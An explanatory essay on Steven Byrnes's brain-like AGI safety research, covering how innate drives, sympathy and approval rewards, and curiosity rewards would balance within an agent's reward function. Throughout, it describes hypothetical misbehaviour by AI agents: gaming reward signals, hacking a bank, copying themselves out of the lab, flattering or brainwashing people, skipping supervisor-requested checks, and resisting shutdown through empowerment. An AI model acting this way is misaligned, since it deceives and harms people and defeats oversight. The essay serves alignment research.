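# Balancing an alignment drive against the other innate drives of a brain-like AGI

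## Why a brain-like AGI would have several innate drives

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn and plan by methods similar to those of the human brain. "General" means that it could do the whole range of things people do, including long, open-ended projects such as founding a company and running it for years. Such an agent would learn by reinforcement. A fixed piece of code, the reward function, would score what is happening at each moment, and the agent would come to want the things that tend to go with high scores. Each built-in term of the reward function is an innate drive. Brains appear to do something similar, and they score many things at once, such as food, pain, warmth and company.

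Designers who want a brain-like AGI to care about people, or to let people correct it, could write a drive for that purpose. This alignment drive would be part of the same reward function as the drives that make the agent competent and useful, and its effect would depend on theirs.

In the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, with ongoing revisions), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that every human desire, whether for lunch or for justice, comes directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for an equivalent function, and its programmers could fill it with anything. He considers it an open problem what they should put there to make the AGI care whether people live or die.

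No brain-like AGI exists. Byrnes expects one to overtake language models on the way to superintelligence, but he estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95% of people in AI safety think language models are already on a smooth path there. If they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety, as an otherwise sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk concedes. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* in early 2026, Byrnes said he was somewhat surprised by what language-model agents could do, but still expected them to struggle with novel tasks. By the end of the year, these agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

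### How such an agent learns and chooses

The design is called actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes illustrates it with a trip to the sweet shop in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The paper is a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning who also expect agents of this general sort.

When a child eats a sweet for the first time, the reward function, which has a term for tasting sugar while hungry, returns a high score. The learning rule then raises the estimated value of whatever the child was thinking about just before, so the idea of eating sweets becomes appealing in itself. These learned estimates make up the value function, or critic. A week later, the actor, which is the part of the system that generates thoughts, produces the thought of going to the sweet shop. The model, which is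 the child's knowledge of what leads to what, supplies the details: the shop is round the corner, it sells sweets, and the child can eat them. Because the thought now includes eating sweets, the value function rates it highly, and the child sets off before tasting any sugar. When the child eats the sweet, the reward function scores it. If the sweet tastes bad, the score falls below the estimate, and the learning rule lowers the estimate for next time.

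So the reward function scores the present and does the training, while the value function scores plans and guides the choice. (Byrnes thinks that some human drives also respond to thoughts directly, which blurs the line a little.)

The reward function and the value function can disagree, as when a person is deciding whether to try a highly addictive drug. The reward function would score the drug very highly, but only after the first dose. Until then, the value function rates the plan by what the person has learned about addiction, and many people decline. Some people also alter their own future rewards. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone. This is prudent from the person's point of view, but Byrnes asks readers to take the point of view of a programmer who wrote the reward function and now finds the agent editing it. Designers write only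 the reward function, but the agent acts on the value function, so an alignment drive changes behaviour only through what the value function has already learned from it.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes maps this design onto the brain according to which parts learn from scratch. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the human brain to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are noise early in life and become useful through experience. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains evolved rules, which Byrnes compares to the part of a tax program that attaches a certain form to returns from a certain state. For example, one rule gives a cold body goosebumps, and another makes a mouse run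 when a dark shape expands overhead. The innate drives are the rules that compute reward. Byrnes argues that squirrels and humans have cortexes that run vaguely similar learning algorithms, and that squirrels end up burying nuts and humans seeking status largely because different rewards trained them.

The Steering Subsystem has its own crude senses, which can detect sugar, pain or a looming shape, but it has no representation of debt, popularity or justice. Those concepts are stored in the Learning Subsystem, in places the genome could not specify beforehand. An innate drive for altruism is therefore some circuit that leads people to sometimes find helping others rewarding in itself, not the dictionary concept of altruism.

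This raises the question of how such a circuit could respond to something as abstract as a colleague's good opinion. Byrnes proposes, in Asterisk's summary, that the Learning Subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors. Each learns to forecast one steering signal, such as the onset of crying or goosebumps, from the thoughts that tend to come before it. The Steering Subsystem can then react to a forecast of crying without representing what the sad thought was about. If this is right, the designers of an alignment drive would have to start from signals available before the agent has learned anything, and rely on learning to attach them to the right concepts.

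Biological evidence partly supports the theory. Asterisk reports that Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for a large stock of species-specific rules. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron feeding different compartments of its learning centre, which looks more like many training signals than one. Neither finding tests the theory as a whole. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because some define the term more broadly than others.

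If this picture is roughly right, it explains why evolution produced many drives instead of one. A reward for surviving or reproducing would arrive too late to teach an animal anything. Intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration arrive early and often, and the habits they teach later help the animal survive and reproduce. A designer who wants an AGI to achieve a distant goal faces much the same problem.

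### Which drives developers would install

Byrnes sorts everything that might go into an AGI's Steering Subsystem into three categories.

Category A holds the competence drives, meaning whatever a system needs to become intelligent. His tentative list, with a question mark after every entry, consists of curiosity, a pull towards things like people, language and technology, and some general help in setting up the learning architecture.

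Category B contains all other human innate drives. It includes hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders, along with the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness.

Category C is any other drive a programmer might think of, however unlike an animal's. Byrnes's examples are a drive to increase a company's bank balance, a drive to invent a better solar cell, and a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, which nobody knows how to code.

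An alignment drive could be a copy of human sympathy or the human wish for approval (Category B), or it could be something new (Category C).

Byrnes puts social instincts in Category B because he thinks general intelligence does not require them. This classification matters because if intelligence did require them, every capable AGI would have some version of them. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well, and they understood language, science, other people and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. An AI that could do all that would count as an AGI. Yet their social instincts were very different from most people's. He also cites people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, but their social drives differ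 widely.

The sociopaths Byrnes describes show that intelligence can coexist with very weak concern for others, but not that it would develop in an agent with no interest in people. They grew up among people with ordinary social drives and could learn from them, and by Byrnes's account they were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. Byrnes allows that intelligence may depend on such interest when he lists attention to humans as a possible competence drive. An agent with that drive could still pay close attention to people without caring about them at all.

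Understanding ethics also doesn't supply the motive to act on it, so concern for people has to come from the reward function. A sociopath can correctly answer quiz questions about what is honourable. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's *The Psychopath Test*, in which attempts to teach psychopaths empathy made them better at faking it. He makes the same point about machines in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. If the reward for MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, is set to zero at every step, it will produce random outputs forever and won't start pursuing justice.

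Byrnes suspects that everyone's drives have adjustable strengths, and that sociopaths differ from other people in having a drive so weak that it is effectively absent, not in how their circuits are built. If so, including a social drive in an AGI would determine little about its behavior until someone also chose the drive's strength.

Byrnes expects developers to install competence drives because an AGI won't work without them, and invented drives because they are the obvious ones to write. A machine-learning engineer who wants an agent that makes money will write a reward function based on the bank balance. This will work until the agent is capable enough to discover that borrowing, or breaking into the bank's website, also raises the balance. He expects developers to leave the human social drives until AGIs are already running, because nobody knows in detail how the brain implements them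 and a team can build an AGI without finding out. As a sign of the field's priorities, he remarks in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

This prediction about people could be wrong. One reader of Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton suggested that developers may have to stop agents from gaming their rewards anyway to reach extreme capabilities, in which case they would develop tools for alignment while building the product. Byrnes agrees that ordinary debugging works on present systems, where developers see bad behaviour, adjust the reward and train again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can form plans such as copying itself out of the laboratory, because correcting the reward after the agent has done so would be too late.

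Even if developers add an alignment drive, the agent would still need other drives. It needs competence drives, at least early in training, to become capable. It also needs preferences about how the future turns out. Byrnes argues that an agent without them would get little done and would lose to a less cautious firm's agent.

### The balance as a formula

At each moment *t*, the reward that trains the agent is a sum over all its drives:

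R(t) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) wᵢ rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the signal from drive *i*, positive or negative. The weight wᵢ is a number the designers choose for that drive. The context gate gᵢ(s) is a multiplier that depends on the situation *s* and can raise, lower or switch off the drive.

Gates of this kind are common in animals. When the body is undernourished, the Steering Subsystem starts rewarding the cortex for getting food and reduces sensitivity to pain. Young songbirds have a drive to match the song of an older tutor. When a bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the tutor's version. According to Asterisk, the same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a mate. The gate on "match the tutor" is then near zero. The formula is a simplification, even for brains. Byrnes warns that a phrase like "pain is bad" is shorthand for many innate circuits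 that trigger and gate one another.

Suppose an agent can finish a job early by skipping a check that its supervisor asked for. Skipping the check produces a signal of −1 from the alignment drive, which has a weight of 3, and +1 from a drive to complete tasks, which has a weight of 2. With both gates at 1, the total is −3 + 2 = −1, and the agent learns not to skip checks. If the job is twice as valuable, the task signal is +2 and the total becomes −3 + 4 = +1, so the agent learns to skip checks even though the weights are the same. It also learns to skip them if the job keeps its original value but some feature of the situation halves the gate on the alignment drive, because the total is then −1.5 + 2 = +0.5.

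In both of those cases, the alignment drive works as its designers intended and responds to the right thing, but the other drives outweigh it. People face similar conflicts. Byrnes discusses a captured revolutionary who must choose between torture and betraying a secret, and says that the outcome depends on how the pain balances against the drive to feel liked and admired. The social reward is as real as the pain, but it may not be larger.

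The other failure is that the agent exploits the alignment drive's signal, earning a good score in a way the designers did not want. This can happen even when the alignment drive completely dominates the sum. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which in code is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to lies that something detects. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives a second example, in which a capable planner rewarded for making a person happy would have a reason to drug that person by force.

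A larger weight can help a drive that is being outweighed, but it does not repair a signal that the agent can exploit, and it may even do harm. For example, tripling the penalty for detected lies triples the agent's incentive to lie more carefully as well as its incentive to be honest.

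## What the alignment drive could be

Byrnes takes most of his ideas for an alignment drive from the innate drives that sometimes make people kind and honest. He reasons that since some people act in ways that lead towards a good future, some reward function must be able to produce the motives behind those acts. He concentrates on two signals. Sympathy Reward is the reward or penalty a person gets from believing that someone they care about feels good or bad. Approval Reward is the reward or penalty a person gets from believing that someone they care about thinks well or badly of them. He has also sketched a term that is based less on biology and scores plans by whether "the humans will remain in control". Each of these would lead a capable agent to a different outcome if it were the agent's only strong drive.

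### Sympathy Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes a signal that is positive when a friend or an admired person seems to feel pleasure and negative when they seem to suffer. The signal depends on what someone believes about the other person's feelings, so hearing that a friend abroad is ill triggers it, just as seeing the friend in pain does.

Byrnes uses spiders to explain how this could work. The genome can specify a rough detector for a big spider in view, but not for a spider that has gone behind the sofa. If the penalty for a nearby spider came only from the visual detector, closing one's eyes would end it, and people would soon learn not to worry about spiders they can't see. He thinks brains avoid this because learned predictors feed into the reward function, so the thought of a nearby spider produces a real penalty. The same arrangement would let sympathy extend to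 people who aren't present.

An agent driven by sympathy alone would want to maximize pleasure and minimize displeasure in the world by any means. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls this bliss-maxxing. The agent might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He doesn't consider this the worst possible future, but he thinks the vast majority of people would reject it. The drive would still be working properly, since a person on the drip does feel pleasure.

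People feel a weaker version of the same urge. Byrnes says sympathy gives us some motive to put an unhappy person into an experience machine (an imaginary device that supplies a pleasant illusory life) against their wishes, or to slip antidepressants into their drink. He puts past lobotomies in the same category. Most people don't want to do these things, which he attributes to Approval Reward, a drive that usually outweighs this motive.

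Sympathy also rewards looking away, because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about and thinking about something else brings relief, just as helping does. Byrnes finds this less puzzling than the fact that people ever keep their attention on a suffering friend. His explanation is that they like to imagine being seen as compassionate, that anxiety keeps their attention on the suffering, and that other social drives such as love may play a part. An agent with only sympathy would have none of these to keep its attention there. It would also be easy to manipulate by faking distress.

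### Approval Reward

Approval Reward is the same kind of signal in the special case where the other person is thinking about you, such as when a listener's face lights up in conversation. It makes people want to be liked, get credit for helping and avoid blame for harm.

How an agent with only this drive would behave depends on when the approval counts. If only immediate approval matters, the agent would flatter people. If researchers asked it for a plan to make superintelligence safe, it would look for the answer that pleases them now, whether or not the plan would work. Byrnes points out that wrong plans already convince people in this field, since its specialists constantly disagree with each other.

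Counting eventual approval instead would be worse. The agent would then have a reason to take over the world and brainwash people into adoring it. It might even modify human brains so that people could feel more adulation than is now possible.

### A term for human control

Byrnes sketched the control term in an earlier essay, which he excerpts in *Reward Function Design* (2025). His example is an AI that makes paperclips. The AI scores every plan separately on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and the idea that the humans will remain in control. It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

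This term compares a plan with a learned concept, unlike sympathy and approval, which respond to feelings. It does this whenever the agent considers a plan, before the agent acts. That makes it more like part of the value function than a term in the reward function, and designers would need some way to build it into the value function.

The concept "will remain in control" applies to the whole course of the plan. If the concept were "will ultimately wind up in control", the agent could disempower everyone now and hand power back much later.

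An agent with only this term would have little reason to do anything, since sitting still leaves people in control. It becomes dangerous when it also wants something else and looks for the easiest plans that fit the concept. The concept is vulnerable because, as Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, and it is very hard to draw a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them. An agent could leave every decision to people and still talk them into choosing what it prefers.

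Installing such a motive is also a problem. Byrnes does not know how to make a complicated idea expressed in words the target of a ruthless optimizer. He has some ideas for installing targets that are simple or concrete, that can be checked immediately against ground truth, or that relate to people's feelings. Human social drives are about feelings, which gives them an advantage here.

### Whether empathy would arise by itself

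Designers might not need to write an alignment drive if the architecture produced concern for others on its own. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it does, at least in a basic form.

He argues that an agent can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a model that estimates rewards it has never received. (This model does roughly the job of the value function here.) The model takes as input the agent's internal description of a situation. An efficient agent will use much the same concept of being hurt for everyone, because separate concepts for itself and for others would at least double the storage and data it needs. Its description of "she is in pain" will therefore be similar to its description of "I am in pain". If the reward model generalizes smoothly, it will give both a negative value, and even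 an agent with a purely selfish reward function will mind someone else's pain.

If Millidge is right, empathy should be stronger towards those more similar to oneself, it should come in degrees, and nearly all mammals should have some. He cites findings that people empathize more with their own group and with species more closely related to us, and that rats will forgo food if the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat. An AGI trained on human writing might represent human experiences as similar to its own, although its lack of a human body would make this less likely.

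Byrnes objected in the comments that the empathy would not last. If the only reward is for eating chocolate, the agent might at first expect a reward when it sees someone else eating chocolate. But it gets no chocolate itself, so the learning rule lowers that expectation each time, just as it does for a sweet that tastes bad, until the empathy is gone.

Byrnes developed the point in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, and people pick up both with a fork, but an adult doesn't like feta just because they like tofu. "Me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are also easy to tell apart, since only the first fills my stomach. Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, and that the overlap between the concepts is permanent. But he claims that the overlap can't keep motivating anyone unless some mechanism blocks the correction.

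Millidge accepted part of this. He replied that people often do lose empathy with age and exposure, and agreed that strong optimization would probably erase the effect. He sees the spillover as a base signal that evolution or a designer can build on.

A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that the correction might never happen, because in a very social species the well-being of others often predicts one's own. Byrnes answered that people drop such lessons when circumstances change. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough.

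One experiment counts somewhat against that answer. According to USC Dornsife, psychologists at the college linked another person's joy to participants' own rewards, and the participants came to care more about that person. The effect was subtle, but it lasted after the rewards stopped. However, the participants already had ordinary human social drives, which may have sustained their concern once they were fond of the person. An AGI without such drives would lack that support. Byrnes's argument is stronger on the point that matters to a designer, because spillover empathy is the kind of error that the learning rule corrects.

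### The proposed circuit

Byrnes thinks a dedicated circuit blocks the correction in people, and he describes this hypothesized circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He is confident about some of its general ingredients, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus the relevant neurons might be. To have something equivalent, an AGI would need concepts of human feelings that the reward function can read, a way of applying them to people, and a reward that follows.

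Since the Steering Subsystem can't look up "Zoe is sad", it has to rely on the small learned predictors described earlier. Byrnes proposes that they learn from a person's own feelings. When someone is in pain and attending to it, a predictor links the active pattern in the cortex to the pain signal. Part of that pattern is also active when the person thinks about somebody else's pain, so the predictor can respond then too.

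Byrnes considers several ways to do this in an AGI. Designers could give it human-like emotions and copy the biological method. They could instead let it watch people until it forms concepts of their emotions, then find and label those concepts in its network. He leans towards labelling, but sees a dilemma. If the programmers keep updating the labels, the agent will eventually reach situations where the labels are wrong. If they stop, the labels will become outdated as the agent's understanding changes. He has little hope for writing the concepts by hand, because the hard part is capturing how each emotion relates to faces, words and situations, which the agent has to learn.

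The agent must then apply these concepts to a person. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem has crude detectors for faces, voices and human movement, which switch on a flag meaning roughly "thinking of another person". Learned predictors can also switch it on when nobody is there. For a fraction of a second, the brain attends to the other person instead of its own bodily sensations, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is how Zoe seems to feel. The predictor also stops learning during that moment. Otherwise, empathy would be corrected away as in the chocolate example, because the predictor responds to Zoe's pain but no pain follows in one's own body.

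For this step, Byrnes would give an AGI ordinary machine-learning detectors for faces and speech, tuned to people and not to animals. He would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself. Errors about who counts as a person would start at this step.

The last step turns the apparent feeling into reward. Byrnes presents it as a diagram, which one can simplify to a product:

r = f × a × p

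Here *p* is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel, and is negative for displeasure. The factor *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The factor *a* is the brief jump in physiological arousal on noticing the person, and it tracks how much seems to be at stake. Suppose a neighbour and a boss are both friends, with *f* = 1, and look equally displeased, with *p* = −1. If *a* is 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the boss, the penalties are −1 and −3, so the strength of the drive depends on context.

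Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain the desire for approval. When Zoe makes eye contact or walks up and says "hey", the flag switches on while she is thinking about me. The pleasure or displeasure the circuit picks up then is mostly about me, so I learn to want her good opinion. Someone whose circuit fires mainly in these encounters would come to care more about admiration, while someone whose circuit also fires at a glimpse of a stranger would come to care more about how others are doing. Byrnes suggests this is why compassion and the desire for admiration vary somewhat independently between people, but he hasn't tested it.

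Byrnes's account also suggests how to train an AGI. He would have it watch a lot of video, which can produce sympathy but not approval, since the people on screen aren't thinking about the AGI. It would need live conversations for approval, in which someone gives it a problem and says "great!" when the AGI solves it. Programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts. If his account is right, the balance between the sympathy and approval drives would depend on the mix of video and conversation as well as on the drives' weights.

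A drive of this kind can respond only to feelings. The Steering Subsystem has signals for pain and arousal, but it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. Respect for people's rights or stated wishes would have to come indirectly, from how people feel when others respect or ignore those rights or wishes.

### From imagined approval to pride

Since thoughts can trigger these rewards, a person can get Approval Reward while alone by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. The reward is much weaker than the one from real approval, but it is immediate. Byrnes suspects that many people do this 10,000 times a day without noticing, and he thinks the resulting feeling is pride. Over the years, they build a self-image around what the people they admire would approve of.

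*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) uses an example to explain why this matters for AI. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick would please the real Hugh later, but while Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad and Alex is inclined to drop it. Other motives can still outweigh this one.

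Byrnes compares this with the "approval-directed agents" that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in the 2010s. Such an agent asks what a person, as they are today, would think of each plan. In Alex's case, the imagined Hugh evaluates the plans. The agent will usually reject manipulation, because people don't want to be manipulated, whereas an agent that tries to maximize a person's evaluation has a reason to manipulate that person.

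The resulting desire is non-consequentialist, because it concerns what Alex is doing and what sort of person he is, and no later outcome can make up for acting against it. Byrnes's clearest evidence is that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, though nobody schemes to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. He thinks such desires keep people from bliss-maxxing, and he knows of no other way to make an AGI scrupulously honest and sincerely helpful.

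An imagined judge may differ from the real person, and a reader of the essay objected that nothing would correct it if it drifted from what is good. It may also be no help with plans the real person couldn't understand, such as a proposal in some future branch of physics. Byrnes says he doesn't yet know whether the idea leads to a safe AGI.

It is also unclear whether pride would still motivate an AGI that became very powerful. Byrnes describes himself as unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. If his honesty depends on that fear of discovery, a superintelligence that could lie without any risk of being caught would have no such restraint. On reflection, he doesn't think it does, because he worries about being caught even when the listener wouldn't mind the lie, and it hardly bothers him to annoy people by disagreeing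 in public when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he fears failing to be honest and correct. His evidence is only his own introspection, though, and he says that motives robust to extreme imbalances of power arise only in certain conditions.

Those conditions concern how a person comes to be proud of something. Byrnes's example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. On what Byrnes calls the person-first path, Bob admires people who love wine and takes it up to be like them. On the desire-first path, Bob starts out loving wine, so he comes to admire others who love it and then feels proud of being the kind of person they would admire.

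Byrnes distrusts the person-first path for an AGI. If the AGI wants Hugh's approval, Hugh will express approval in every rewarded episode, but not every one will involve honesty. The AGI will probably learn to seem honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier than learning to be honest. He prefers to start with an innate dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding. Such an AGI might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in being clear and truthful itself. He explains his own scrupulousness this way, but is unsure about the mechanism. He admits that the plan is convoluted and that nobody would think of it without the human example. The plan would also make the alignment drive depend on something close to curiosity, which designers would want for other reasons.

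### Social drives to leave out

The same circuit produces spite when *f* is negative. Byrnes calls pleasure at an enemy's suffering Schadenfreude Reward. He calls the reverse of Approval Reward Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights. He would leave both out of an AGI by keeping *f* always positive.

He calls this easy and obvious, since neither reward would then occur. An AGI without spite could still oppose bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give it enough reason.

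Byrnes fears that an AGI that had never felt spite might misread people who do, because the circuit detects other people's feelings through concepts built from one's own. He says that AGIs may need a very low level of spite after all, or may need it only temporarily during training. Labelling the concepts from outside might avoid the problem.

He would also rather not give an AGI bloodlust, teenage angst or status-seeking, and he sees no use for lust, play, loneliness or the drive to feel feared in alignment. Status-seeking would be the hardest of these to leave out because, by his account, the wish for prestige comes from Approval Reward.

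### Corrigibility or honest truth-seeking

Designers could aim these drives at different final motives. One obvious choice is corrigibility, which Byrnes uses in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* to mean being a helpful assistant that supports people in whatever they would be doing anyway. (Some researchers would instead make deference to human control an AI's sole objective, as Robert Wiblin explains in his introduction to an interview.) Byrnes concludes that corrigibility is worse and harder to achieve than a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would have read-only access to books and websites, try to work out what to do about the arrival of superintelligence, and tell people what it found, whether or not they welcomed it.

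Byrnes argues from a scenario in which one group already has a powerful brain-like AGI and others are at most a year or two behind. An AGI that safely cures cancer would do little to protect the world, because some other group would soon build one that escapes control. He therefore wants a motive that engineers can install, that the people in charge will accept, and that helps protect the world within months. Most people who had a corrigible assistant would use it for something other than that protection.

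The technical objection is based on what a drive for approval does on its own. A corrigible AGI will flatter people if it wants their immediate approval and brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval. If it takes pride in being helpful, as most people understand helpfulness, it will still flatter, because people don't usually think it kind to keep pressing someone who is making an important mistake. An AGI that takes pride in pressing the point is the same as the truth-seeking AGI.

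Byrnes also considers the counterargument that a flattering assistant could still be useful on tasks where people can check the results. He replies that he knows of no such task that would protect the world from a rogue superintelligence. That reply depends on the scenario. If there were more time or other safeguards, an assistant that did checkable work well would look much better. Another objection is that a truth-seeking AGI could probably convince people of anything, so a mistake in its motives would be disastrous. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks a mistake in building a corrigible AGI would be just as bad.

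Byrnes expects the plan he chose to fail, and prefers it only because the others he can think of seem worse. People might not believe the AGI if it recommended something drastic. The AGI would also still need some desire for approval from real people, because it is supposed to inform them, and that desire invites flattery. Its concern for the future would also have to be of the right strength, since it would escape and act on its own if it cared too much and neglect the questions that matter if it cared too little. Byrnes tentatively believes that there is a workable middle, because some people seem to be in it.

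## Curiosity and other drives needed for competence

An agent that knows nothing acts more or less at random. It rarely does anything that a task reward or an alignment drive would reinforce, so it has little to learn from. Researchers call this the sparse reward problem, and a common solution is to add a drive that rewards exploration from the start.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. Agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start, and the maze gave no other reward. Agents with only that reward never found the room. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. But a curiosity drive also competes with the other terms in the reward function.

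### Rewards for curiosity and influence

With curiosity added, the agent's total reward is

r = r_task + β r_curiosity

Here r_task stands for everything else in the reward function, including any alignment drive, and β is the weight on curiosity.

Burda and colleagues used prediction error as the curiosity signal. The agent has a model *f* that takes its current view x_t and its action a_t and predicts what it will see next. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

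r_curiosity = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

The function φ reduces an image to a short list of numbers, because predicting every pixel worked badly. The model trains on each outcome, so its prediction errors shrink in familiar places. Since the agent is rewarded for these errors, it has to go somewhere new to keep getting rewarded.

Other versions reward novelty directly, for instance by counting visits to each state and giving larger rewards for rarely visited ones. Random network distillation (RND), which appears in several experiments below, trains one network to copy the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copying error is high for observations unlike any the agent has seen, so it serves as a measure of novelty.

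Curiosity alone can produce a surprising amount of skill. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as the only reward, and one version of their agent still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In some games, though, curious agents did worse than random ones. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more disappear, so the agent learned to keep hitting them. It also learned to stay alive, since dying brought back the familiar opening screen. The researchers suspect that curiosity works in these games because designers lead players from one novelty to the next.

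Empowerment is a reward for having influence over one's surroundings. Formally, it is the mutual information between an agent's actions A and the states S′ that follow:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H measures uncertainty in bits, so empowerment is how much learning the agent's action reduces uncertainty about what happens next. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four unlocked doors and picks one at random. Its next room is uncertain by 2 bits, and knowing its choice removes all that uncertainty, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks the doors, every choice leaves it in the hall and its empowerment is 0. The drive therefore favours keeping options open. A switched-off agent has no influence, so empowerment directly opposes an alignment drive meant to make the agent accept shutdown.

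### How curiosity can displace other drives

Suppose an agent must choose between a one-off task reward of 5 and staying beside a source of endless novelty, which gives a curiosity signal of 1 at every step. The weight β is 0.1. The discount factor is 0.99, which means that a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay. Staying is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

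This is twice the task reward, so the agent learns to stay.

Any β below 0.05 would reverse the choice, but the threshold depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.999, staying is worth 100, and β would have to be below 0.005. A smaller reward that never stops is therefore enough to make a more farsighted agent stay. If the novelty instead wore off by 10% per step as the agent learned, staying would be worth only 0.1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.92, and the agent would take the 5.

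The 5 could equally come from an alignment drive, such as a reward for abandoning an interesting experiment when a supervisor asks. Curiosity would then outweigh that drive.

Random noise is endlessly novel to an agent that seeks prediction error, because even a perfect model can't predict it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. It later became known as the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment. Burda and colleagues carried out the experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

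The noisy-TV problem also occurs in environments where nobody has deliberately added a television. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) mention an agent learning to play Pokémon that had a version of it. They add that RND is less susceptible to noise but tends to make agents seek risks once they have used up the easy novelty.

### Newer curiosity rewards

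An early remedy was to reward the agent for improving its predictions, since it can't learn to predict pure noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this idea in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement in the agent's model.

However, improvement is hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several rewards in a world where some cells are predictable and others random. Raw prediction error failed completely. Schmidhuber's second reward from 1991, which is based on the drop in error after a single learning update, left the agent's model with an average error of 2.94 after 35,000 steps. Agents that moved at random did better, with 2.35. A single update can produce a large drop on any cell, including a random one, so the agent earned reward for progress that wasn't real. The paper's own method uses a learned critic to reward cumulative improvement, and it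 got the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than Schmidhuber's did.

Rewarding progress deals with noise, but an agent can also make progress forever on something useless. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes imagines a curious AGI that spends eternity running Rule 110 in its head and ignores the physical universe. Rule 110 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, and it generates endlessly complex patterns. The AGI might also study the shapes of clouds and pay no attention to people. This is why his list of competence drives includes a pull towards people, language and technology. In human newborns, the brainstem's face detector seems to provide a pull towards people.

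Researchers have also used curiosity rewards to train language models. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes CDE, a method that adds a curiosity reward to training on problems with checkable answers. The reward combines perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to the model, with the disagreement among several critics.

*What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports on agents that take in images, reason in words, and learn puzzles such as Sokoban from a task reward plus a curiosity reward based on prediction error. Parts of the system learned at different rates, and the curiosity reward vanished too early in training, a problem the paper calls curiosity drain. Its remedy makes the agent revisit familiar states and examine them in finer detail.

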